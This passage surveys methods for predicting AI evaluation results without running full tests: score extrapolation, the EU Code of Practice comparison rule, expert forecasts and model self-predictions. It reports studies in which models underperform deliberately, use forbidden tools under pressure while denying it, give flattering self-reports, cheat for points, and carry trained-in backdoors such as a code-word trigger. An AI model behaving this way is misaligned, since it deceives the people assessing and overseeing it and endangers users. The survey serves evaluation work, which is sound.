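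For predicting a model's score, data from models with similar results seems to matter more than data from the same developer's models. When Bowyer and colleagues excluded every model from the target's family, such as Google's or Meta's, their best method's error was still only about 1.5 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that removing a model's relatives did not clearly reduce accuracy, but removing the models with the most similar scores did. Prediction may therefore work for a new supplier's agent if its abilities are ordinary, but may not work for a familiar supplier's new agent if it is much better than the last one.

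Errors also have a typical direction. Bowyer and colleagues noticed that their best method predicted scores too low for the strongest systems and too high for the weakest. In a test of dangerous skills, this would favour approval by making an unusually capable system look less dangerous. It would do the same in a test of safe behaviour, where a high score is good, by making an unusually unsafe system look safer.

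### Attempts at a remedy

One remedy is to keep the source systems up to date. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models more accurately from the middle third than from the oldest third. But this requires paying for a full test of each recent system, and when a system is the first to reach a new level of ability, there are no equally capable systems to predict from. They recommend observational scaling laws for that case, a method by Ruan and colleagues that estimates how performance on a given task rises with general ability. This method makes the extrapolation explicit, but its predictions hold only if the trend continues beyond the data.

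In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) try to get more information from old results by comparing what models wrote as well as whether they passed. Their method converts questions and answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and it counts two models as alike if they respond similarly to similar questions. The models don't need to have answered the same questions, which is useful because in public records they rarely have.

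In one collection of 16 tests, with eight questions per test, the method's average error was 6.0 points, compared with 8.1 for the plain average of the eight answers. In a second collection of 18 tests, its error was higher than the plain average's (10.9 points against 9.2), although combining it with other estimates reduced the error to 7.3. When a model had answered no questions from a test, the method's error was well below that of matrix completion in the first collection (7.0 against 9.6) but almost the same in the second (10.4 against 10.5).

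These are real gains when data are scarce, but they don't solve the problem of stronger targets. Helm and colleagues prove their main accuracy result by assuming that the target and the earlier models come from the same distribution, and a much more capable target violates that assumption.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Under European rules, one model's assessment can already reduce the testing another needs. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for independent outside testing of the most advanced models for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking. A developer can skip the outside tests for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

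The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the Code appeared, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- The developer has no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

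The new model has to meet three more:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

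The ceiling on scores is the best-supported of these conditions. It excludes new systems stronger than any tested before, the case in which prediction failed most clearly. It also makes sense for risks that depend on skill: if the reference model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, a model with no more knowledge of biology probably can't either, even if it refuses no requests.

The ceiling is much weaker evidence about risks that depend on how a model behaves. A new version can have the same skill as the old one but refuse fewer harmful requests, for example because further training weakened its safeguards. Capability benchmarks would not detect this, and the safety studies give little reason to expect one kind of safe behaviour to follow from another. The third condition covers tendencies and safeguards, but only differences the developer knows about, and a developer who runs few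 safety tests will know of few.

The benchmarks can also be misleading. A model that deliberately underperforms could more easily stay below the ceiling. The developer has all the answers needed to check for this, either with the person-fit statistic or by comparing the model with its earlier versions.

The margin of error matters a lot, even when it is described as "negligible". Suppose the two models are equally capable, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of ten benchmarks. With no margin, the new model would score at or below the reference model on all ten only about once in 1,000 tries. Nearly every honest application therefore needs the margin to pass, but a developer who sets it after seeing the scores can make it as wide as necessary. The assessor should ask for a margin fixed in advance and based on the number of items in each benchmark.

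There may also be little evidence about the reference model itself. A model can qualify because it was on the market before July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, so a comparison with it could miss a risk that nobody measured.

Comparing individual answers would test the claim that two systems are similar better than comparing totals, with little extra work. Suppose the bank approved version 1 of its agent last year after a full assessment, and the supplier describes version 2 as no more capable and no less safe. The assessor can run both versions on the same 300 random scenarios. If version 2 fails three scenarios that version 1 handled correctly, and passes the three that version 1 failed, the totals are identical. But last year's assessment would be a poor guide to where version 2 goes wrong, and the bank should test it as a new agent.

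## Experts and language models guessing a score before the test

Sometimes the assessor has no answers from the new system, on this test or any other. For example, the bank's supplier may have announced an agent that nobody at the bank has run yet. The assessor knows the agent's name, maker and release date, and she has the scripts of the 10,000 scenarios. An expert or a language model could use this information to estimate how well the agent will do.

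### A competition in predicting answers

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, which Stanford AIMS Lab runs for this year's NeurIPS conference, tests how well such knowledge predicts whether an AI system will answer a question correctly. Teams had until 20 November 2026 to submit, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. Each entry is a program that receives a question's text and a description of the system, including its name, developer, release date and settings. The program returns the probability that the system answered correctly. It may consult approved language models but may not search the web, and the organisers keep the scoring benchmarks private.

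For each system and benchmark, the organisers set aside a random half of the questions for scoring. The program sees the other half one question at a time, and either reveals the system's recorded result or skips the question for good. It can reveal up to 31 results. The organisers combine the Brier scores from six stages, from B₀ with no results revealed to B₃₁ with 31:

score = 0.1B₀ + 0.2B₁ + 0.2B₃ + 0.2B₇ + 0.2B₁₅ + 0.1B₃₁

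Always predicting 50% still scores 0.25. The first three stages carry half of the weight, so the competition rewards programs that predict well from very little information.

A very simple entry shows how much the revealed results can do by themselves. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, used no language model and ignored the text of the questions. Their program starts with a guess m, counts it as two answers, and after n results with s correct predicts

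(2m + s) / (2 + n)

If m is 50% and the system gets two of its first three questions right, the prediction is 60%. The program scored 0.188 in its only online run, about a quarter better than always answering 50%.

The improvement came from the revealed results. On the public practice benchmarks, the program's Brier score fell from 0.253 before the first result, slightly worse than always guessing 50%, to 0.174 after 31 results. Ergun and colleagues had calculated their starting guesses from 17.7 million public results, but starting every system at 50% did just as well overall.

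### How many real answers a guess is worth

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) looked for a better starting guess. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 what share of a benchmark's questions a given system would get right. The prompt gave the system's name, provider, release date and settings, and up to eight sample questions. It also included eight examples from other benchmarks, each with a system's measured accuracy, to show Claude what scores to expect.

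Their program pulls Claude's estimate a quarter of the way towards 50% and then counts it as four answers. If Claude estimates 90%, the starting guess is 80%. After two correct answers out of three, the prediction is (2 + 4 × 0.8) / 7, or 74%.

The team judged the guesses by how many of a system's own graded answers would give an equally accurate estimate. If k of n randomly chosen answers are correct, a simple estimate of the system's accuracy is (k + 1) / (n + 2). A guess is worth n answers if n is the smallest number at which this estimate's expected squared error is no larger than the guess's.

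For example, suppose an agent's true accuracy is 80% and Claude guesses 65%. The guess is off by 0.15, so its squared error is 0.0225. The simple estimate has an expected squared error of 0.0237 after five answers and 0.0206 after six, so it takes six answers to beat the guess. Shan and colleagues averaged the squared errors over many systems and benchmarks before making this comparison.

They did this for two sets of cases, where a case is one system on one benchmark. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the guessed and actual scores, in percentage points.

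| Cases | Error of a 50% guess | Error of Claude's estimate | Worth in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277, on 24 competition benchmarks | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| 400, on 44 benchmarks collected later | 25 | 13 | 8 |

The figure of four is rough, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10. In simulated competitions, Claude's estimate reduced the Brier score before the first answer from 0.250 to 0.221, and after about seven answers the starting guess hardly mattered. In trial runs on the competition's hidden benchmarks, the Brier score before the first answer was 0.199, and the estimate helped in 33 of 39 cases. But on eight public benchmarks that the team had never used in development, the estimate made no measurable difference overall, helping on five and hurting on three.

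Eight answers are useful to an assessor who has none, but they add almost nothing to 300 runs. Near a strict limit, this formula can also wrongly fail a system. Suppose the bank's agent passes 297 of 300 scenarios and Claude's estimate is 99%, which is exactly right. The program first lowers that estimate to 87%, and the combined prediction is a failure rate of 1.2%. The agent would exceed the 1% limit because of an adjustment designed for benchmarks on which systems fail far more often.

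### Claude knows systems better than questions

Shan and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between systems Claude could guess. On one benchmark, let a be the systems' true accuracies and e the errors of Claude's estimates, after subtracting the average error. The share known in advance is

K = 1 − Var(e) / (r × Var(a))

where r corrects for the luck involved in testing systems on a limited number of questions. On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, the share was between 50% and 89%.

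Like a correlation, this share is not affected by an error that all the estimates have in common. If three agents pass 70%, 80% and 90% of scenarios and Claude guesses 50%, 60% and 70%, the share is 100% even though each guess is 20 points too low.

Nearly all of this knowledge comes from the system's name. Given five sample questions and only the name, Claude put 81.7% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 82.0% when it also had the rest of the description. In a smaller test without the name, provider and release date, its estimates were hardly better than a constant guess. The language model therefore has little information for estimating the score of an agent that a supplier builds to order and gives a new name.

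Claude was much worse at judging which questions are hard than at comparing systems. On four of five large benchmarks, its system estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, while its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. The exception was a benchmark of factual recall, perhaps because it is easier to judge how obscure a fact is than where a chain of reasoning will go wrong. In the simulated competitions, adding only the difficulty ratings improved the overall score by 0.002, and adding only the system estimates improved it by 0.007.

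This kind of guess is least useful to the bank's engineer. The ratings describe how hard a question is for a typical system, so even good ratings would miss failures specific to this agent.

### Predicting from a description of the test

A developer planning a new benchmark may want to estimate a model's score before the questions exist. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 1,519 papers. For each score, they wrote a description of the test that covered the task, data source, scoring method and prompting method. They removed the benchmark's name and all numerical results, then asked other language models to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

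GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Its error on the 63 safety results in the 2025 set was 15.8 points. Guessing the average score for every test would have been off by 21.4 points on the earlier results and 23.0 on the later ones. GPT-5 improved on that, but an error of 15 points is still too large for almost any decision about a particular system.

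Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning also found the task hard. They made 20 predictions each from the same descriptions, and their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average. GPT-5 did better on the same items, but seven students are too few for a general comparison.

The predicted order was more useful than the predicted scores. The researchers compared parts of the same benchmark that the same system had taken under the same conditions. GPT-5 picked the harder part much more often than chance, and it beat a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, by nearly 20 percentage points, although its score predictions were only 4 to 5 points more accurate. A team with ten ideas for tests and money for three could reasonably use such predictions to choose. GPT-5 was also more accurate when it was more confident. In a later trial on newly published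 results, its average error was 14.1 points overall but 9.3 on the 23 of 79 predictions in which it had more than 50% confidence.

Park, Mendes and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy. In 34, the prediction was too close to the score from random guessing, and in 32, GPT-5 underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps. The second fault matters most for agents, because long tasks give them more chances to go wrong.

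These descriptions came from finished papers, whose writers already knew which details mattered. A real proposal for a test would probably be vaguer and lead to worse predictions.

### Remembering a result or forecasting it

A language model that has read a benchmark's results in training can repeat them instead of forecasting. That is harmless if the assessor wants a published score, though looking it up would be safer. But nobody has published results for the bank's private scenarios, so a study in which the model can recall results will overstate how well it will predict at the bank.

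The usual check is to compare results from before and after the predictor's training cutoff, the date its training data end. All the systems and benchmarks behind the 50% to 89% figure predate Claude's June 2026 cutoff. On eight benchmarks released after it, Claude ordered pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than a rule that ranks newer systems higher. The 90% interval runs from −1 to +6, so Claude may be no better than that rule.

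A drop after the cutoff could mean that the model had memorised earlier scores, or that newer systems are harder to rank. To help separate the two, Shan and colleagues added a regression that could not have memorised scores, because it uses only features such as a model's size, version number, provider and release date. On a public table of scores, Claude's advantage over ranking by release date fell from 16 points for systems released before its cutoff to 8 for later ones. The regression lost about as much, which suggests that much of the fall came from the newer systems being harder to rank. Claude's remaining advantage came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against everyone else's, and within either group it did no better than release dates. Published scores on other benchmarks gave the most accurate ranking of the newer systems, with 83% of pairs in the correct order.

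Hiding names is a weaker check of whether Claude had memorized the scores. Its estimates became nearly useless without the system's name, but that would happen whether it had memorized particular scores or only learned the system's general reputation. Telling it the benchmark's name barely improved the estimates, but this may not be evidence against memorization, because Claude may already have identified the benchmark from the sample questions.

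Predicting results on the day they appear is the strictest test. Park, Mendes and colleagues had GPT-5 predict 79 results from 52 newly released papers before search engines had indexed the papers. Its average error was 15.0 points without web search and 14.1 with it, about the same as on older results. When the researchers first let GPT-5 use its built-in search on the older results, about 70% of the papers containing the answers became identifiable, so they switched to a search tool that excluded those papers.

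Claude's estimates lost most of their advantage on new benchmarks and GPT-5's did not, but the two models were given different tasks. GPT-5 estimated how hard a new test would be for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which people had written about for years. Claude predicted which of several systems would do better on the same new test. The bank's assessor has both a new test and a new system, and neither study gives her much reason to be confident in estimates for that case.

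People, like language models, can remember the results they are asked to predict. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), researchers asked people to predict advances in AI that had already happened, and told them to skip any they recognised. The participants got 73.0% of yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same evidence. The reliability of this comparison depends on how well participants noticed when they were remembering a result.

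### Experts checked against a direct test

Forecasts about future events avoid this problem, but the researcher has to wait for the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters predicted when AI would reach certain abilities. The answer came unusually quickly for one of these abilities, matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments with viruses.

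The median respondent expected a model to match the top team only after 2030, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to run the test, and by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. SecureBio also found that models had begun to surpass experts about a year earlier, so the forecasters were partly wrong about systems that already existed.

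The error mattered because the experts' other forecasts depended on it. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Most of them thought AI was far from matching the top team, though by their own estimate this would make such an epidemic five times as likely. The test took months to run, and an assessor who had relied on the expected date might have postponed it for years.

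Forecasters do better on ordinary benchmarks over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people predicted the best scores any AI system would reach by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected fast progress.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
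| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts were off by about 10 points on average, and the largest error was on the benchmark closest to a dangerous skill. Some respondents had expected developers not to publish high hacking scores, for fear of scrutiny. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did.

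Forecasters in other surveys also expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions they had answered in 2022, and both the experts and the general forecasters had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

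Correcting for this by assuming that AI is always more capable than experts think could lead to errors, as a trial of laboratory skills shows. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with internet access only and some with language models as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

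| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| General forecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone, median | 12% | 27% |
| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated the result. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups is uncertain. It is also unclear which group an assessor should ask. The general forecasters did best here, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that such forecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had over the previous 18 months.

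The virology test measured whether a model can answer hard questions, and the laboratory trial measured whether a beginner with a model can do the work. Experts expected models to succeed on the test later than they did, and they overestimated how well beginners with a model would do in the trial. An assessor who raised every forecast of AI ability to make up for past underestimates would have made the laboratory forecast worse.

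## Asking a system to predict its own behaviour

The assessor can also ask the bank's agent how often it would make a transfer that it should refuse. This takes a few words of output instead of 10,000 runs. The agent's answer may also have an advantage over an outsider's guess, because the network making the prediction is the same one that would handle the scenario.

### Why a system might know more than an outsider

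*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model might predict its own behaviour through self-simulation. Suppose somebody asks a language model for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". The model might first work out that it would write "Fuji", an internal step that an outsider can't see, and then answer "u".

To test for such an advantage, they trained two models on up to 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour, then had both predict how the first would behave on new tasks. If the examples were the only source of information, the first model should do no better than the second. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. When both predicted GPT-4o's behaviour, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama scored 36.6%.

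The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Before the special training, the models predicted themselves about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Even afterwards, they could not predict features of long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage on the question closest to safety, whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5%.

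Later work has weakened the case for introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two had different training data. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own internal activity. A simple classifier given only the input text did as well or better, so the models may have inferred the labels from the text rather than by introspection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and outside models with two small models and found no advantage for self-prediction.

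### Nine evaluations and their controls

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked questions much closer to the assessor's. Their nine evaluations covered factual knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy (giving in to the user), cheating for points, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, two kinds of behaviour by an airline's customer-service agent, and extreme scenarios such as blackmail. The 12 entries were six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), which were each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

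The sycophancy evaluation works as follows:

1. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. After each correct answer, a simulated user insists that a different option is right. The researchers record how often the model abandons its correct answers in each subject.
2. They describe this situation to the model and ask how often, out of 100 times, it would change its answer.
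3. They calculate the correlation between predicted and measured rates across 23 subjects that they had set aside for the final test.

If a model abandons 40% of its correct answers in law and 10% in chemistry, a useful prediction is higher for law. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, which does not rank the subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar score such constant predictions as zero.

A positive correlation would still not prove self-knowledge, because a model could have learned from its training data how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore added controls that predict a model's behaviour without asking it about itself. They asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", used what other models said about themselves as predictions for this model, and averaged the other models' measured behaviour. When Llama saw the exact sycophancy questions, its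 predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with its behaviour, compared with +0.37 for the other models' average behaviour.

The table gives the average correlation over all models and evaluations that the researchers could score.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| **Description of the situation** | |
| Model asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
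| Model asked in which of two situations it is likelier to act | +0.22 |
| **The model's measured rates in other conditions** | |
| Model asked about itself | +0.19 |
| Outside model given the same record | +0.28 |
| **The exact items** | |
| Model asked about itself | +0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | +0.35 |
| **No questions to any model** | |
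| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. The +0.35 is probably partly due to averaging, which cancels some of the error in individual answers. A more direct test compares each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and +0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so they described AI assistants in general about as well as they described that model.

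### Was there anything to know?

If all models behaved alike, no model could have special knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliably measured variation is specific to one model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the measurement noise. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the specific share is about 21%.

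The share was only about 4% for factual knowledge, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. It was about 97% for the airline agent's rule-breaking, the closest of the nine evaluations to the bank's problem. In that evaluation, the agent can change real bookings in a test database, and a simulated customer keeps demanding a change that the airline's policy forbids. The average behaviour of other models did not help predict the agent's behaviour (the correlation was −0.09), so self-knowledge could have added the most here. Self-predictions had a correlation of +0.01 when based on a description and +0.11 when based on the exact items. These correlations come from only seven conditions per model, but they show no sign of hidden self-knowledge.

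The average behaviour of other models is therefore a useful predictor only for some behaviours, such as cheating for points, where the correlation was +0.89. It also requires someone to have run the same test on other models, and like any inference from source systems, it will miss whatever is unusual about the target.

Showing a system the exact items also saves little money when each item is a single question, because the assessor could run the question for about the same cost as asking for a prediction. A prediction would save substantial money on long tasks, but the system has to forecast the whole interaction from the opening situation alone. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that this may partly explain the weak results for agents.

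### The flattering bias

The models made more flattering predictions when the question named them than when it was about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions were 15 percentage points lower from a description and 9 points lower from the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, their predictions were 7 points higher from a description and 2 points higher from the items, so they were not just giving low numbers whenever a question was about them.

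Across all nine evaluations, self-reports from a description averaged 19 points below measured behaviour, and predictions from the exact items averaged 9 points below. When the equivalent questions were about AI agents in general, the answers were 7 and 2 points too low. Asking about AI agents in general mainly reduced the bias, as happens when carers answer from the patient's perspective.

The smaller bias partly comes from errors that cancel. On cheating for points, the general question gave rates 31 percentage points too high, while the models' reports about themselves were 2 points too low. The average size of the error was large for every method: 25 points for self-reports from a description, 23 for self-reports with the exact items, and 18 when the prediction was the average behaviour of other models.

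The bias was largest on PropensityBench, an evaluation that puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. Every model predicted that it would practically never do so, but the models that the researchers could score used the tool in about 42% of cases. Three of the 12 entries, GPT-5.5 at both settings and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, never used it in the final test, so their predictions were accurate. However, the other models made the same prediction, so an assessor could not have used it to tell these three apart from the rest.

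More explicit questions made the denials stronger. When the description stated that the cheating meant picking a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in, and the researchers compare the numbers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour. The resulting predictions had zero correlation with actual behaviour. These attempts don't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting, but either would make the denials worthless as evidence.

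### Larger models and self-training

Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17). With the exact items, the correlations were +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller ones. The frontier models also predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Across all 12 entries, the more capable ones tended to give better self-reports, but 12 is too few to distinguish this from chance, and a larger study might still find a real improvement.

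A developer could instead train a system on records of its own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues did. But the same network produces the behaviour and the prediction, so training that adjusts one can also change the other. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how far they lean towards saying "yes" to questions about themselves, and found that the training changed this tendency in all four. Qwen2.5-72B's new predictions matched its old behaviour (a correlation of 0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, but their figures show a lower correlation with its old behaviour (0.74) than with its new behaviour (0.93).

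If the bank trained its agent this way, the assessor would have to test the trained version as a new agent. The bank could avoid that by deploying the original and using the trained copy only as a predictor. But the copy would then be another statistical model fitted to measured answers, and it might be accurate only for the kind of question in its training data.

The trained models' ability to predict their own behaviour did turn out to be narrow. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training, Llama's accuracy in predicting features of a single answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on the evaluations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. They hypothesise that a network computes its next answer while it reads the prompt, so training can teach it to report that answer, but that the rate of a behaviour over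 hundreds of situations doesn't exist in the network at any one moment. This would explain why Binder and colleagues' success did not extend to the questions an assessor asks.

### Self-reports that revealed hidden behaviour

The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from a method that changes how the model processes the question. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used seven versions of the model Qwen3-14B with a behaviour that somebody had deliberately trained in. One version switched to French after a code word, and another slipped poisonous ingredients into fish recipes. An eighth version had no hidden behaviour and served as a control. The method has three parts:

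1. Run the model on its own training data and on ordinary prompts, and calculate the average difference in its internal activity. This difference should represent what the training added.
2. Train a small add-on, called an adapter, that keeps this pattern active while the model answers general questions, such as whether anything about its replies is unusual.
3. Penalise the adapter when the internal activity drifts away from plain English description, so that the model describes the behaviour instead of performing it.

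The researchers asked 100 questions five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers named the behaviour. The average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models and then applies it to new ones. The new method named a wrong behaviour in 29% of all answers, and the earlier one in 59%.

To check whether the model was merely repeating its training data, Kutsyk and Zieliński also applied the method to the French-switching model at five points during its training. The hit rate was at most 8% while the model had learned little or nothing of the behaviour, and above 50% once it had mostly learned it. Some reports also went beyond the training examples. A model trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions reported a general tendency to say untrue things, and it did so in other settings. However, independent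 raters agreed with only about 30% of the reports that an automatic judge had classed as general in this way.

These results are compatible with *Strangers to Themselves*, because the two studies tested different things. Blandfort and Pawar asked ordinary models how often they would do something. Kutsyk and Zieliński looked for a behaviour that training had recently added, without asking how often it occurred. Their method needs the model's weights and training data, which the bank's supplier may have but the bank probably doesn't. It also doesn't reliably identify what triggers the behaviour. A model might correctly report that it switches to French but give a false trigger, and the assessor needs the real one to know which customers are at risk.

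### Stated preferences that predicted choices

Stated preferences have predicted some choices very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two possible donation recipients at a time, from a list of 72. In separate conversations, the models then advised a user where to donate. The correlation between a model's preferences and its advice was 0.94 to 0.98. The models also more often refused to give advice when they liked the recipients less.

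The link was much weaker when the behaviour was less similar to the question. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to a reading test would earn money for a given recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. Where the researchers report the size of the effect, it was less than one percentage point. They found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but those tests were too small to detect a slight one.

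The correlation is high largely because choosing a favourite charity and recommending one are nearly the same task. Blandfort and Pawar also object that studies of this kind lack a predictor that never queries the model. If most models prefer the same charities, one model's stated preferences would predict another's advice just as well.

Other studies found that predictions worked best for choices that resembled the questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to some of a model's choices between pairs of outcomes predicted 94.4% of its other choices of the same kind, but, as the title indicates, such preferences failed to motivate behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a model of preferences to systems' answers and used it to predict their moves in economic games. In every game,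 the systems earned more for themselves than their answers implied. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Gap* that the mismatch between stated values and choices also depends on how researchers ask the questions.

The accuracy of a model's predictions about itself can also depend on whether the question and the behaviour occur in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours, such as how carefully they intended to play a card game. When the task followed in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as high as in people. General personality questionnaires did not predict behaviour. When the task came in a new conversation, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy,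 which suggests that the models had been following their own earlier answers. The new-conversation test is the relevant one for a bank, because its customers always start a new conversation.

### What the assessor can do with the answer

A self-prediction is most useful as a source of ideas for tests. The assessor can show the agent pairs of situations and ask in which one it would be more likely to make a forbidden transfer. This question worked best among those based only on a description, perhaps because the agent doesn't have to state an incriminating rate. The assessor can also ask where AI agents in general go wrong, and run the scenarios it suggests. She will waste a few runs when a suggestion is wrong, but any that is right gives her a real failure to show the supplier.

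These runs have to come out of her budget of 300. If she uses 50 on scenarios the agent suggested, she has 250 random ones left for estimating the failure rate. If none of those fail, the upper end of the 95% interval would be 1.5%, compared with 1.3% for 300. She could use failures among the 50, like those that simulated customers provoke, to find what to fix, but not to estimate how often the agent fails.

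The agent's assurance that it would never make a forbidden transfer should not reduce her testing at all. On PropensityBench, systems that used the forbidden tool gave the same answer as systems that didn't. If safe and unsafe agents are equally likely to say "never", and she thought there was a 30% chance that the agent exceeds the bank's limit, she should still think it is 30% after hearing the answer.

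## Estimating behaviour after release by replaying earlier conversations

An assessor who can't rely on an agent's self-predictions can look at how it treats customers. If the agent is a new version, the old version's logs already contain customers' requests. OpenAI uses such logs to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. It announced this method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the method.

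As with simulated customers, evaluators run the actual system under test. Messages that users wrote to an earlier model stand in for those of future users, and the model's tools are sometimes replaced with substitutes too. Evaluators predict that the new model will misbehave as often with future users as it does in these replayed conversations.

### How the replay works

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
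2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every known kind of misbehaviour, and grade the replies. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast.
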